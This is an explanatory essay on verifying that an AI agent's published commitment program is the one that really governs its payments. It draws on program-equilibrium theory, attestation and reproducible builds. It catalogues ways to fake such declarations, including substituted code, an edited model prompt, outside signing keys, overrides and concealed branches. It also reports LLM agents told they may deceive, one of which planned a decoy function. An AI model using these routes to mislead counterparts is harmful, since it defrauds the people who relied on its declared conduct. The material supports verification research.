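# Checking that an agent's declared commitment program is the one that decides its actions

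## What has to be true before a declared program can be relied on

An AI agent is software that acts for a person or an organisation, for example by negotiating, buying, signing contracts or moving money. In many such agents a *learned policy* makes the choices, meaning a neural network or language model whose reasoning nobody can read off its code. The *operator*, whoever controls the machine the agent runs on, can still publish a short, readable program and declare that it decides one kind of action, such as paying, while the learned policy handles the rest. The published code is the *declared program*, the action it governs is the *covered action*, and the party who has to decide whether to rely on the declaration is the *counterpart*.

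Game theory gives the reason for wanting a readable commitment, but reading the declared program is not enough. The counterpart also needs to know that the program runs and that the covered action can happen only through it. The latter property is *exclusivity*. A *second decision path* is any way the covered action can happen other than through the declared program as published, and most of the work of checking a declaration is ruling out such paths.

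### Programs that read each other

Two agents, A and B, have each promised the other a payment. Each can cooperate by signing the payment or defect by keeping the money. They choose at the same time and meet only once. The points below are each agent's payoff, with A's first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The standard letters for its four payoffs are T = 5 for the temptation to defect, R = 3 for the reward of mutual cooperation, P = 1 for the punishment of mutual defection, and S = 0 for the "sucker" who cooperates alone. A earns more by defecting whatever B does (5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects), and the same goes for B. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only *Nash equilibrium*,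 a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed what the players choose. Each player submits a program, and a shared computer runs them all. A program, as von Neumann had pointed out in the 1940s, is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can open and compare. That makes the following a legitimate thing to submit:

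```
if my program = the other player's program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Later authors call it CliqueBot. If A and B both submit it, the texts match, both cooperate, and each gets 3. If B submits anything else, the texts differ, A's CliqueBot defects, and B can earn at most 1. B therefore has no reason to switch, and neither does A. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the one-shot game, even though cooperating would be a mistake without the programs.

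Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) restate the set-up in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Let run(p‖q) be the action that program p returns when given the text of q. The outcome of the pair (p, q) is (run(p‖q), run(q‖p)). The pair is a *program equilibrium* if neither player can raise its own payoff by submitting a different program. Two programs that always defect also satisfy this, so readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

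Tennenholtz's second theorem goes further. A player's *threat point* is the highest payoff it can get when the others act to minimize that payoff; in the example this is 1. For any payoffs that the players can reach by independent choices, including random ones, and that give each player at least its threat point, some program equilibrium yields exactly those payoffs. In the construction, all players submit the same text, which assigns each a part by player number and punishes anyone whose text differs. The resulting payoffs can be unequal. If the text has A always cooperate and B cooperate with probability 3/4, A expects 2.25 points and B expects 3.5, both above the threat point of 1.

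If two people write CliqueBot independently and one names a variable differently, their programs defect on each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, therefore study programs that run the opponent's code instead of comparing it. The simplest, from earlier work by Oesterheld, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. The ε keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a program that looks for a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

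### The code the other side reads and the code that acts

All of these results share an assumption, and Critch and colleagues write it down most plainly. In their Python notation an agent comes in two pieces: a function that returns an action, and a piece of text, `.source`, attached to it. The outcome of a game between A and B is

```
(A(B.source), B(A.source))
```

Each function receives the other's text, and the theorems assume that this text, stored in `.source`, is a "valid copy" of the function's code. Python does not enforce this. An operator can write a function that always defects and attach CliqueBot's text to it. When this function plays an honest CliqueBot, the texts match, so the honest CliqueBot cooperates and gets 0 while the defector gets 5.

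In the equilibrium proof, a deviation earned 1 because the other program could read the deviating program. The same deviation earns 5 if the agent declares a different program from the one it runs. DUPOC is just as vulnerable, because its guarantee rests on the soundness of its proof system, and a sound proof about a program's text establishes what that text would do if run, not that the agent runs it.

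Tennenholtz also assumes that the strategies the programs select actually happen, though he notes that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to carry them out. The assumption is harmless in a matrix game but not when payments are involved, because a program can return "cooperate" on a machine that never sends any money. So for the code the other side reads to be the code that acts, the text must match the running program, and that program's output must be carried out.

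### Why anyone puts a readable program around a learned policy

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, give two reasons why an operator cannot simply publish the learned policy instead of a separate declaration. First, a modern policy network may have billions of parameters. A second network that took them all as input would have to be larger still, and the first would then have to grow to read the second. Second, the parameters describe behaviour poorly. Reordering a network's hidden units leaves its function unchanged, and two training runs from different starting points can give similar policies with entirely different numbers. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of an opponent such as a large neural net, which rules out DUPOC. Simulation still works on an unreadable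 program, but only if the counterpart has a copy to run and it is a copy of the program that acts.

A short program avoids these difficulties because people can inspect it, test it and sometimes verify it formally. It is natural to let the learned policy read messages, haggle and draft, and to let the declared program, called a *wrapper* in this role, decide whether the payment goes out.

The value of a declared program depends on how much of the decision is made in the part the counterpart can read. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, doubts that the wrapper does much. Glass argues that a practical entrant in a program game would submit code that sends the opponent's source to a language model and acts on the summary it returns. The program layer would then be "vestigial", and players may as well publish their strategies in prose. This is right for some wrappers. If the declared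 program is one line that calls a model and returns its answer, the counterpart learns almost nothing from reading it. But CliqueBot doesn't call a model, and neither does a program that pays on delivery and otherwise refuses, so the counterpart can read how they decide.

### Experiments in which the assumption holds by construction

Language models now write programs for these games. The results show what happens when the counterpart already knows that the declared program decides the agent's actions, so they aren't evidence that declared programs work among real agents, where the counterpart would have to check this.

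In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a grid game about collecting coins. In the main experiment, Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, wrote a strategy in words and turned it into a Python function, with ten rounds of rewriting in each of ten runs. Every function received its opponent's complete current code as an argument. The researchers' own software ran both functions, so no player could show its opponent one program and run another. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list this perfect transparency as a limitation.

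Within those limits, cooperation was fairly easy to achieve. In a side experiment, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for programs that cooperate when the opponent's code is similar to their own, without requiring identical text or coordination between the two programs' authors. Across ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed a round of mutual cooperation. This partly fixes CliqueBot's brittleness.

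Agents could still try to deceive through the text of their programs, and the researchers told some of them that they might do so. In the coin game, one such agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and exploit it, while a decoy function with a harmless name made the program look like a simple greedy rule. The program it delivered has bland helper names but no decoy, so a careful reader could have found the code that predicts the opponent's move. Deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents overall. But in real declarations, an operator who can't swap the program still has good reason to write one that people misread.

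Lin and colleagues use the same kind of set-up. A language model, o4-mini, writes policy code in response to the opponent's code, and the experimenters run the result in a sandbox and then in the game. They name two settings where handing over one's true code makes sense, self-play and fully cooperative settings in which nobody gains by deceiving. Neither applies when a counterpart needs to check a declaration.

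In Glass's experiment, the declared text determines the action even more directly. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum with the other or keeps it all, and each player's strategy is a prose document. The experimenter gives both documents to a language model (Claude Opus 4.6 in the main runs), which applies the dictator's. Conditional cooperators did best. Glass's published decisions also allow a rough estimate of how much a player could gain if its document did not determine its actions. Eight of the nine strategies share with Mirror, which shares with whoever would share with it, and only one shares with Selfish. With an endowment of 60, as in Glass's worked example, the scoring formula gives Selfish about 40.4 and Mirror, the winner, about 59.1. A player who published Mirror's document but acted as Selfish would have scored about 64.5, more than any honest entrant.

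### Four questions for the counterpart

In the laboratory, a neutral experimenter runs both programs, which ensures that each agent acts on the program it declared. Outside the laboratory, no neutral party does this, so the counterpart has to check for itself that the declared program is the one running. This check involves four questions.

The counterpart has the published text of the program, but the machine is remote, so the counterpart has to find out whether that program is the one that was loaded. Under the "valid copy" stipulation, this is assumed.

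The declared program must also have produced the output being checked. Even if the right program is in memory, the message "cooperate" could have come from somewhere else. *VET Your Agent* (2025) formalizes this requirement as an authentication scheme, in which one procedure produces a proof from the record of a run and another, the checker, takes a message and a proof and accepts or rejects. Honest proofs must always pass. The scheme is *sound* if every adversary with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting the checker to accept a message that the agent did not authentically produce.

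*Can anything else take the action?* Soundness in that sense does not rule this out, because it constrains only messages that arrive with a proof. A bank executes a transfer from someone with the right credentials without asking for a proof of authorship. A second program with those credentials could therefore empty the account a moment before the declared program sends a perfectly authenticated "cooperate".

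The declared program must still be in use when someone relies on it. The agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment rewrote their programs before every round, so a check in round three did not apply to round four. Commercial software changes less often, but the operator usually decides when.

### Hashes and signatures

Nearly every method of answering these questions uses two tools from cryptography.

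A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, even a tiny change to the input gives a very different one, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different files with the same hash. The hash therefore serves as a fingerprint of the file. A and B could compare 64 characters instead of two whole programs and reach the same verdict as CliqueBot. As with CliqueBot, one extra blank space in a program would make the comparison fail.

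A hash identifies a file but doesn't show which file a machine is running. Once A's operator has published CliqueBot, anyone can compute its hash, including an operator who runs a different program.

A *digital signature* ties a message to the holder of a secret. The signer generates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private one and gives out the public one. The signer computes a signature from the private key and a message. Anyone with the public key can then test whether the signature fits the message, and the test fails if a single character of the message has changed. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly make a signature that passes. The signer usually signs the message's hash, so signing a long program takes hardly more computation than signing a short one.

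Suppose A's operator signs the sentence "the program with this hash decides my payments". B can verify who made the claim and show it to others later. But B cannot tell whether the claim is true, because an operator running the always-defecting program can sign the same sentence. A signature is evidence about the running program only if the signer can observe what the machine has loaded and the operator cannot obtain a false report from the signer. This is the idea behind a *trusted execution environment*, a hardware-isolated area of a processor that the operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter.

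Signatures also matter when the agent acts, because a payment is often just a signed instruction. Anyone who holds the payment key can take the covered action, whatever the declared program returns.

### Five second decision paths

In the example of A and B, A's operator has published CliqueBot and B runs an honest copy. B's program finds that the texts match and signs its payment. A's operator wants the 5 points.

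*Substitution* is the direct way, in which the operator runs a different program from the declared one. For example, the operator shows B the text of CliqueBot but loads a program that always defects. One defence identifies an agent by its code. In *Binding Agent ID* (2025), the counterpart holds a short cryptographic fingerprint of the program, and each output comes with a proof that a program with this fingerprint exists and that running it on the given inputs yields this output. Any modified program has a different fingerprint, so the proof fails. The proof therefore covers both which program was loaded and whether it produced the output.

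The proof, however, treats the program and its inputs separately, and some of the inputs can be private. An agent can therefore have an *unmeasured part*, meaning code, settings, a prompt or model weights that the check does not cover. Suppose A's wrapper signs the payment if the texts match and a language model confirms that B's invoice is in order. The fingerprint covers only the wrapper. If the operator edits the prompt so that the model rejects every invoice, the wrapper still runs exactly as published, and A keeps the money. The wrapper could have exposed this edit by checking a hash of the prompt and the weights. A learned component can also influence the program that calls it.

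With an *outside route*, the declared program and everything around it work correctly, but the action happens through another copy, program or credential. For example, CliqueBot returns "cooperate" and signs, but a second process with access to the same account has already moved the funds. The problem is clearest when the commitment is a refusal. A program that will never sign an order with a certain supplier gives no assurance if another agent holds the same signing key, and even a thorough inspection of the program won't reveal that the other agent has it.

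In an *override*, the operator changes, stops or ignores the program that B checked, without needing a second one. A's operator can install an update between B's check and the payment, switch the machine off once B's payment has arrived, or let CliqueBot return "cooperate" and never send the instruction. Tennenholtz's unstated assumption fails in the last case. The first case is why the question about tomorrow has to be asked separately, since correct answers to the other three can be out of date within seconds.

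A *concealed branch* is behaviour that changes on a rare condition. It fits the definition of a second decision path less neatly, because the branch may be visible in the published code. It belongs on the list because the program with the branch differs from the program the counterpart understood and relied on. Checking that both players submitted identical text does not protect against this. In Tennenholtz's general construction, a single text already gives players different actions according to their player number, so a CliqueBot with an extra line that makes player A defect on payments above 10,000 would match its copy exactly and still cheat B.

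Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested an easier task than spotting such a line. They gave models the code of 239 known strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten straight rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, got 88% right with comments and class names removed, and accuracy across models fell on programs with random elements. Newer models probably do better. But the programs came from a public research library and weren't written to fool a reader, and ten rounds of play would not trigger a condition that arises once in a thousand.

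## How sure a counterpart needs to be

B has read A's CliqueBot and must either rely on it or defect. Let p be B's probability that the declaration is genuine, meaning that A's payment depends only on the published program. To rely on A's program, B submits an honest CliqueBot of its own, which earns 3 if the declaration is genuine and 0 if it is false, or 3p on average. Defecting earns 1 either way, because A then defects too. So B does better on average by relying whenever p is above 1/3.

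### The reliance threshold

In the standard letters, relying is worth pR + (1 − p)S and defecting is worth P. The two are equal at

```
p* = (P − S) / (R − S)
```

The numerator is what B loses by trusting a cheat instead of defecting. The denominator is the difference between B's best and worst payoffs from relying. One third is a low threshold because B risks 1 point to gain 2, and the threshold rises as the loss from being cheated grows. In the table, R = 3 and P = 1 are fixed and only S changes.

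| B's payoff if A cheats | p must exceed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% |
| −1 | 50% |
| −7 | 80% |
| −17 | 90% |
| −197 | 99% |

Ordinary trade is often near the bottom of the table. A merchant who ships goods costing 100 for a profit of 2, and gets 0 by declining, needs p above 100/102, or about 98%.

A's temptation, T = 5, does not appear in the formula, but a larger temptation makes a false declaration more likely and so lowers p. A deposit that A forfeits for cheating raises p by reducing that temptation.

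The probability p also has to cover all five kinds of second decision path at once. If B is 95% sure of having ruled out each kind, and the five judgements are independent, then p is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%. That is more than enough in the original example, but too low if B would lose 7 points by being cheated.

A check raises p by an amount that depends on where B started. Let q be B's probability before the check. Suppose that a genuine declaration always passes and that a false one passes with probability f. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives

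```
p = q / (q + (1 − q) f)
```

With f = 10%, a B that started at 50% ends at 91%, and a B that started at 10% ends at 53%. If the threshold is 90%, the check is good enough for the first B but not the second.

### What slight noise does to a commitment

The starting probability q depends on how A's operator behaves, which depends in turn on what B does with the result of the check. The same loop arises in the economic theory of commitment, where a *leader* moves first and a *follower* sees the move and replies. Bagwell (1995) concluded in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the leader's advantage.

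Turocy (2016) works through Bagwell's numerical example in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. Each player chooses X or Y, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower plays X | Follower plays Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader plays X | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays Y | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader earns 1 more from Y than from X whatever the follower does, and the follower wants to match the leader. If they move at the same time, both play Y and the leader gets 4. If the leader commits first and the follower can see the move, the leader plays X, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 5.

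Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's move that is right 99 times in 100. If there were an equilibrium in which the leader plays X for certain, the follower would attribute any report of Y to error and play X anyway. The leader could then play Y and collect 6, so no such equilibrium exists. The same argument works for any error rate above zero, because by Bayes' rule no report can change q if it is 1. The only equilibrium in *pure* strategies, in which neither player randomizes, is the one where both play Y.

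In reply, *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that this conclusion depends on leaving out *mixed* strategies, in which players randomize. With small noise, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect sight. At 1% noise the leader plays X 99% of the time. A report of Y is then equally likely to be a misreported X (0.99 × 0.01) or a correctly reported Y (0.01 × 0.99), which leaves the follower indifferent. The follower answers such reports with Y about 51% of the time, just enough to remove the leader's gain from cheating. The leader averages about 4.99. Turocy calculates that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the report is right at least three times in four.

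So the game has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and theorists disagree about which to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens also proposed a theory that selects the good one. Schlag (2001) studied the noisy game under a wide variety of evolutionary and learning dynamics and found that almost all of them admit the equilibrium in which the leader has no advantage.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this on economics students in Berlin. Forty students played each version for five rounds, always against a new opponent, and drew numbered chips from an urn to decide whether the follower got a false report. With 1% noise, 19 of the 20 leaders chose the committed action in the last round. With 10% noise, only 7 of 20 chose it at first, but 14 did by the fifth round. In an extra session of ten rounds, 9 of 11 chose it in each of the last three rounds. Followers mostly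 treated the report as the actual move. In the noisy games, those who saw a report of the committed action gave the reply of the pure equilibrium in only 16 of 212 cases.

This is fairly good news for B. A program that relies on A if the check passes and defects if it fails behaves like these followers, with no risk that it will explain away a failed check. The comparison is limited, though, because A's operator can look for the kind of cheating that the check is worst at catching, and the urn draws involved no such adversary.

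The cost of checking raises a similar difficulty. Suppose B can pay for a perfect check. Without it, B gets the larger of 1 and 3q. With it, B gets 3 from a genuine declaration and 1 from a false one, an average of 1 + 2q before the cost of the check. The check therefore adds two thirds of a point at q = 1/3, but only 0.01 at q = 0.99. At q = 0.99, B won't pay even 0.02 to check, and an operator who expects this can cheat without being caught. *The Fragility of Commitment* proves that in many standard games, if the follower faces a small cost to observe the leader's action, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the action were unobservable. Commitment regains its value when players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment even though the follower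 pays for precision. Both findings favour having B check by a fixed rule rather than decide each time whether checking is worthwhile.

### Checks that never fail an honest agent

Bagwell's argument depends on reports that sometimes make an honest leader look like a cheat. Honest proofs always pass a well-built cryptographic check, so the result changes in the running example.

Suppose again that a false declaration passes with probability f, and that B relies after a pass and defects after a failure. Only a false declaration can now fail, so B has no reason to dismiss a failure. If A's operator declares honestly, A gets 3. If the operator cheats, A gets 5 when the false declaration passes and 1 when it fails, an average of 1 + 4f. Honesty is better for A as long as f is below 1/2, so honest declaration and reliance are a pure equilibrium even when the check misses nearly half of all false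 declarations.

False alarms bring back Bagwell's problem, and they happen in practice, for example when a hashed file contains a stray space. If one honest declaration in a thousand fails the check and B is certain that A is honest, B will be inclined to deal with A despite a failure, and A's operator can exploit that. B can avoid this by writing into its own program that it refuses after a failed check, and letting A read the program. B then loses 2 points each time it turns away an honest A, or 0.002 points per deal at that rate.

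The weak spot in this reasoning is f, the chance that the operator's *best* cheat passes the check. If the operator knows one way to cheat that the check cannot detect, f is 1, no matter how many other ways the check catches.

### Holding a player to what others can detect

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, studied the extreme case, in which a principal hires an agent to play a game on its behalf under a contract that the other players cannot observe. Katz asked whether the contract can still work as a commitment.

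Slides by the economist Kockesen show how an observable contract can make a threat credible. A firm considering entering a market gets 2 if the incumbent accommodates it, −1 if the incumbent fights, and 0 if it stays out. Fighting hurts the incumbent too, so a bare threat to fight is not credible. But if the incumbent has signed a contract to pay a third party whatever it gains by accommodating rather than fighting, it loses nothing by fighting, and the other firm stays out if it has seen the contract. If nobody can see the contract, the incumbent is better off without it, and the other firm, knowing this, enters.

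Katz concludes that a contract outsiders can't observe can't serve as a commitment, provided everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. He adds that these conditions usually don't hold. When they don't, terms that a principal writes only to manage its agent can also lead outsiders to see the agent as committed.

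An unverified declared program is such a contract, with the operator as principal. B should expect the operator to run whatever program suits the operator. The side effect also applies here. An operator may wrap its learned policy in a rule against payments above 10,000 because it fears that someone will manipulate the policy into making one. The operator then has its own reason to keep the rule running, so B can put some trust in the rule without any check. This helps mostly with promises to refuse, since few operators need to protect themselves with a rule that makes them pay.

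A later paper, *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007), covers the case where both players sign hidden contracts. The players can then still reach any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game that gives both of them more than they can guarantee themselves. This doesn't help A and B, because their only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

Partial observation is the case that most resembles a real check. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the example of a guard who can stand at one visible post or at either of two hidden ones. An attacker who watches for long enough learns how often the guard is at the visible post, but not how the guard divides the remaining time between the hidden ones. The paper sorts the options of the leader (here, the guard) into classes whose members look identical from outside. The leader can build a reputation for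 how often it plays each class, but not for what it does within a class. A pair of strategies has *no undetectable beneficial deviations* if the follower (here, the attacker) plays a best reply and the leader cannot gain by switching to another strategy that looks the same to the follower.

His example shows how much this costs. The leader picks a row and the follower a column.

| | Left | Right |
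| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row a is the leader's best choice whatever the follower does. Without commitment, the leader plays a, the follower goes right, and the leader gets 2. With full commitment, the leader can promise to play a and b with equal probability, which makes the follower willing to go left, and the leader gets 6.5.

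Suppose the follower cannot tell a from b, or c from d. The promise to play b is then worthless, because the leader would always play a instead. The leader can still credibly promise to play a half the time and d half the time, while the follower goes left half the time. The leader has no reason to switch from d to c, since both give it 2.5. This mix gives the leader 3.5, the best it can do.

The programs that pass the same check form one of Conitzer's classes. If B's check covers a wrapper's code but not the prompt of the model it calls, then wrappers that differ only in that prompt belong to the same class, and B should expect the prompt that serves A's operator best. The share of the system that a check covers is therefore a poor guide to p. A check that always misses the same cheat is worth very little once the operator has found that cheat, even though a check that misses one cheat in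 a hundred at random is excellent.

More commitment power is not always better for the leader either. *The Limits of Commitment*, by Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, studies a leader that can commit only to certain sets of actions. For some collections of these sets, the leader gets less than its worst payoff from moving simultaneously.

### Programs that receive beliefs instead of code

Duclaux and colleagues model limited transparency in the program game by giving each program a *belief* about its opponent instead of the opponent's text. A belief is a list of possible programs with a probability for each, and a *transparency map* determines which belief each opposing program produces. Under full transparency, the belief assigns probability 1 to the true program, which gives the ordinary program game. With no transparency, every opponent produces the same belief, so submitting a program amounts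 to choosing an action in the one-shot game.

A player in this model has *undetectable deviations* if it can replace any program it might submit with one that gives its opponent the same belief and takes any action the player likes. After such a swap, the opponent's program receives the same input and so does the same thing. If the swap raised the player's payoff, the original pair of programs was not an equilibrium. Therefore, in every pure equilibrium, such a player plays a best reply to the other's action, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting. If both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the one-shot game. An operator who can show CliqueBot's text while running any program has undetectable deviations.

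For the cases in between, the researchers adapted DUPOC, the program that cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will. The adapted version adds up the probabilities of the programs on its list that it can prove would cooperate with it. It cooperates if the total reaches α, the *caution parameter*, which plays the same role as B's reliance threshold. Their payoffs are T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, so the break-even point is 1/3, as in the running example. Unlike DUPOC, this version can lose to a cheat, because the real opponent may be one of the programs to which it gave a low probability.

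The experiments use eight programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, a version of tit-for-tat and DUPOC. They blur a program's identity with either a behavioural map, which treats programs as close if they act alike against most opponents, or a syntactic map, which compares the structure of their code. The transparency level t, from 0 to 1, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the map removes. For each combination of t and α, the researchers listed the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common.

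Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency t increases. With the behavioural map and α = 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection. At t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. At α = 0.5 the jump is at t = 0.14 with the behavioural map and t = 0.07 with the syntactic one. At α = 1, where programs require certainty, cooperation requires full transparency. Below the jump, populations settle into defection, except in three narrow windows with the behavioural map, where they cycle.

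Some of the outcomes depend on an open problem about the length of proofs. The researchers assumed one answer throughout. Under the other answer, cooperation still wins at high transparency, but not through a single jump. More importantly, B's requirements shouldn't be taken from these numbers, because each belief comes from the program the opponent really submitted, and none of the eight programs was written to pass for another. The experiments show how much honest information cooperation needs, and a forger supplies none. Duclaux and colleagues also want less of this cooperation, because they worry about AI agents colluding against their overseers.

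### A proof that assumes a truthful oracle

Another approach is to prove that cooperation is the sensible choice and state the proof's assumptions explicitly. *Lean-Verified Handshake* (Ondras, 2026) does this in Lean 4, a proof assistant. People or AI systems write definitions and proofs, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step.

The game is the Stag Hunt. Two hunters who cooperate catch a stag and get 4 points each. A hunter who defects by hunting hares gets 3 if the other hunts the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. A hunter who hunts the stag alone gets 0. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates. If the partner cooperates with probability p, hunting the stag yields 4p on average and hunting hares yields 3p + 2(1 − p), so cooperating is better only if p exceeds 2/3. Defection is therefore *risk-dominant*: it is the better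 choice against a partner who is equally likely to do either. Ondras worries that AI agents that cannot see each other's inner workings will defect for this reason.

Ondras routes all agents through a wrapper. Each agent attests "cooperate" or "defect" to it, and the attestation is binding. He proves that attesting "cooperate" *weakly dominates* attesting "defect", meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. This holds for every two-player game with payoffs in the Stag Hunt order, symmetric or not, and for a class of games with any number of players. Mutual cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium for which no other equilibrium is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

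A wrapper can have this effect by following a simple rule. If both players attest "cooperate", it makes both cooperate, and otherwise it makes both defect. A hunter whose partner attests "cooperate" gets 4 by doing the same and 2 by refusing. If the partner attests "defect", the hunter gets 2 either way. The argument uses only the fact that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, so it would also work for A and B, provided the wrapper really binds both players.

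Ondras's theorem assumes that the wrapper can trust its *oracle*, an outside source of information. He defines a trusted oracle in Lean as one that meets a list of requirements, including that its reports are true. Anyone who wants to use the theorem must first prove that their oracle meets this definition. He gives an example of an oracle that does and another that doesn't, which shows that the definition rules some oracles out. For a real oracle, he sketches how to use remote attestation, in which a TEE platform signs a report of the code it has loaded, but he does not formalize it.

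Other work in Lean makes the same distinction. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) separates what the kernel checks from whether the result holds for a deployed system, which depends on declared assumptions, including that the operating system's hooks intercept every action. *PerMIT* (2026), which proves integrity guarantees for the long-term memory of language-model agents, states that kernel checking does not certify "the correspondence between that model and a deployed harness". It documents ten points where the formal model differs from the full design.

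A proof about a declared program addresses only one of the five second decision paths for B. If the theorem covers every input and the code matches the model in Lean, the published program cannot contain a concealed branch that breaks the promise. B also needs attestation evidence that the machine loaded this code, with the settings and model weights it depends on, and is still running it when B pays. "Routing all agents through the wrapper" further assumes exclusivity, meaning that agents cannot act outside the wrapper, and a report of what a machine has loaded cannot establish that alone. If B is 90% confident that all these premises hold, p is still about 90% after the kernel accepts the proof.

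## Matching the published code to the code that was loaded

A's operator says that CliqueBot runs inside a trusted execution environment. On request, the platform returns a signed report containing a *measurement*, a hash of the code and settings that the machine loaded. Once B has confirmed that the signature is genuine, B needs a *reference value*, the measurement that a machine running the published program would report.

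### Computing the reference value

A's operator can offer B a reference value, but an operator who runs an always-defecting program can offer the hash of that program, and the comparison will succeed. So B should compute the value from the source:

1. Download the published source, in the exact version that the operator claims to run.
2. Install the same compiler and the same version of every library the program uses, including the libraries that those libraries use.
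3. Build the program with the same settings, to get the file that the operator would have loaded.
4. Run the platform's tool that computes the measurement of that file. For Intel's SGX, this tool is called `sgx_sign`.
5. Compare the result with the measurement in the signed report.

Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that B can start at step 4 if the operator publishes the finished file but not its source. But B then has to read machine code to learn what the program does.

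SGX reports also contain a *signer identity*, derived from the developer's public key. It is convenient to check because it stays the same across updates, but A's operator can sign both CliqueBot and an always-defecting program with the same key, so B has to compare the measurement itself.

### Why honest builds differ

The comparison in step 5 often fails for harmless reasons. Compilers write the date or the name of the build folder into the program. File systems list the same files in different orders, and some compilers generate random identifiers. Any of these changes the file and therefore its hash. A *reproducible build* controls for all of them, so that the same source, compiler and settings produce the same file, bit for bit, wherever and whenever someone runs the build.

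Few TEE programs have reproducible builds. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 deployments and could reproduce the measurement of only 10. Of the 115, 88 lacked source code, something to compare a build with, or both. The researchers compiled 25 of the other 27, and three of the ten successes needed information that the developers had not published. Academic prototypes made up over a quarter of the sample and none was reproducible, but the rate among the other projects was still only 12%.

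Most of the failures had mundane causes. For Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, the researchers matched the SGX release only after the developers told them which folder their build servers used. The documentation for Gramine, a tool for running ordinary programs inside SGX, named one version of Linux, but the developers had built the release on another. SGX versions of the NGINX web server and the MongoDB database generate a new certificate during every build, so no two builds can match. The researchers matched the releases of three of the seven non-academic projects that used build tools designed for reproducibility, such as Nix, and three of the 57 whose build system they could not identify.

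The declared program may be only twenty lines long, but the measurement also covers what the machine loads with it, such as an operating system and a Python interpreter, and all of that has to build identically. If it doesn't, B gets false alarms, and after blaming two mismatches on folder names, B may do the same when a third comes from a different program.

B can rely on other people to do the rebuild. Wilde and colleagues suggest that technically skilled users publish the values they have verified. If several independent groups report the same value, an operator who wants to fool B has to corrupt all of them.

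### Public logs of released software

A *transparency log* is a public list of released measurements that the publisher can add to but can't remove entries from without being detected. In a typical design, the entries form a tree of hashes with a single hash at the top. Changing any entry changes the top hash, and anyone who saved an earlier top hash can ask for a short proof that the current list still contains everything the earlier one did. Users should also compare top hashes with each other, because a dishonest publisher could show B a different list from everyone else.

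The log makes it harder to prepare a special version for one victim. If B accepts only logged measurements, A's operator has to put the cheating version on a list that anyone can inspect.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, uses such a log. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company logs the measurements of all code running on the servers and publishes the software image of every production build. A user's device encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements match a logged release, so a server running unlisted software cannot read the request. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log's consistency, download the files for each release and boot the release on a Mac.

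Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish its image, so a device may rely on software that no outsider has examined yet. A bad release would still leave permanent evidence, which strongly deters a company with a reputation to lose but does little to deter an anonymous operator who only needs to cheat B once. Apple also publishes only part of the source, so researchers mostly start at step 4.

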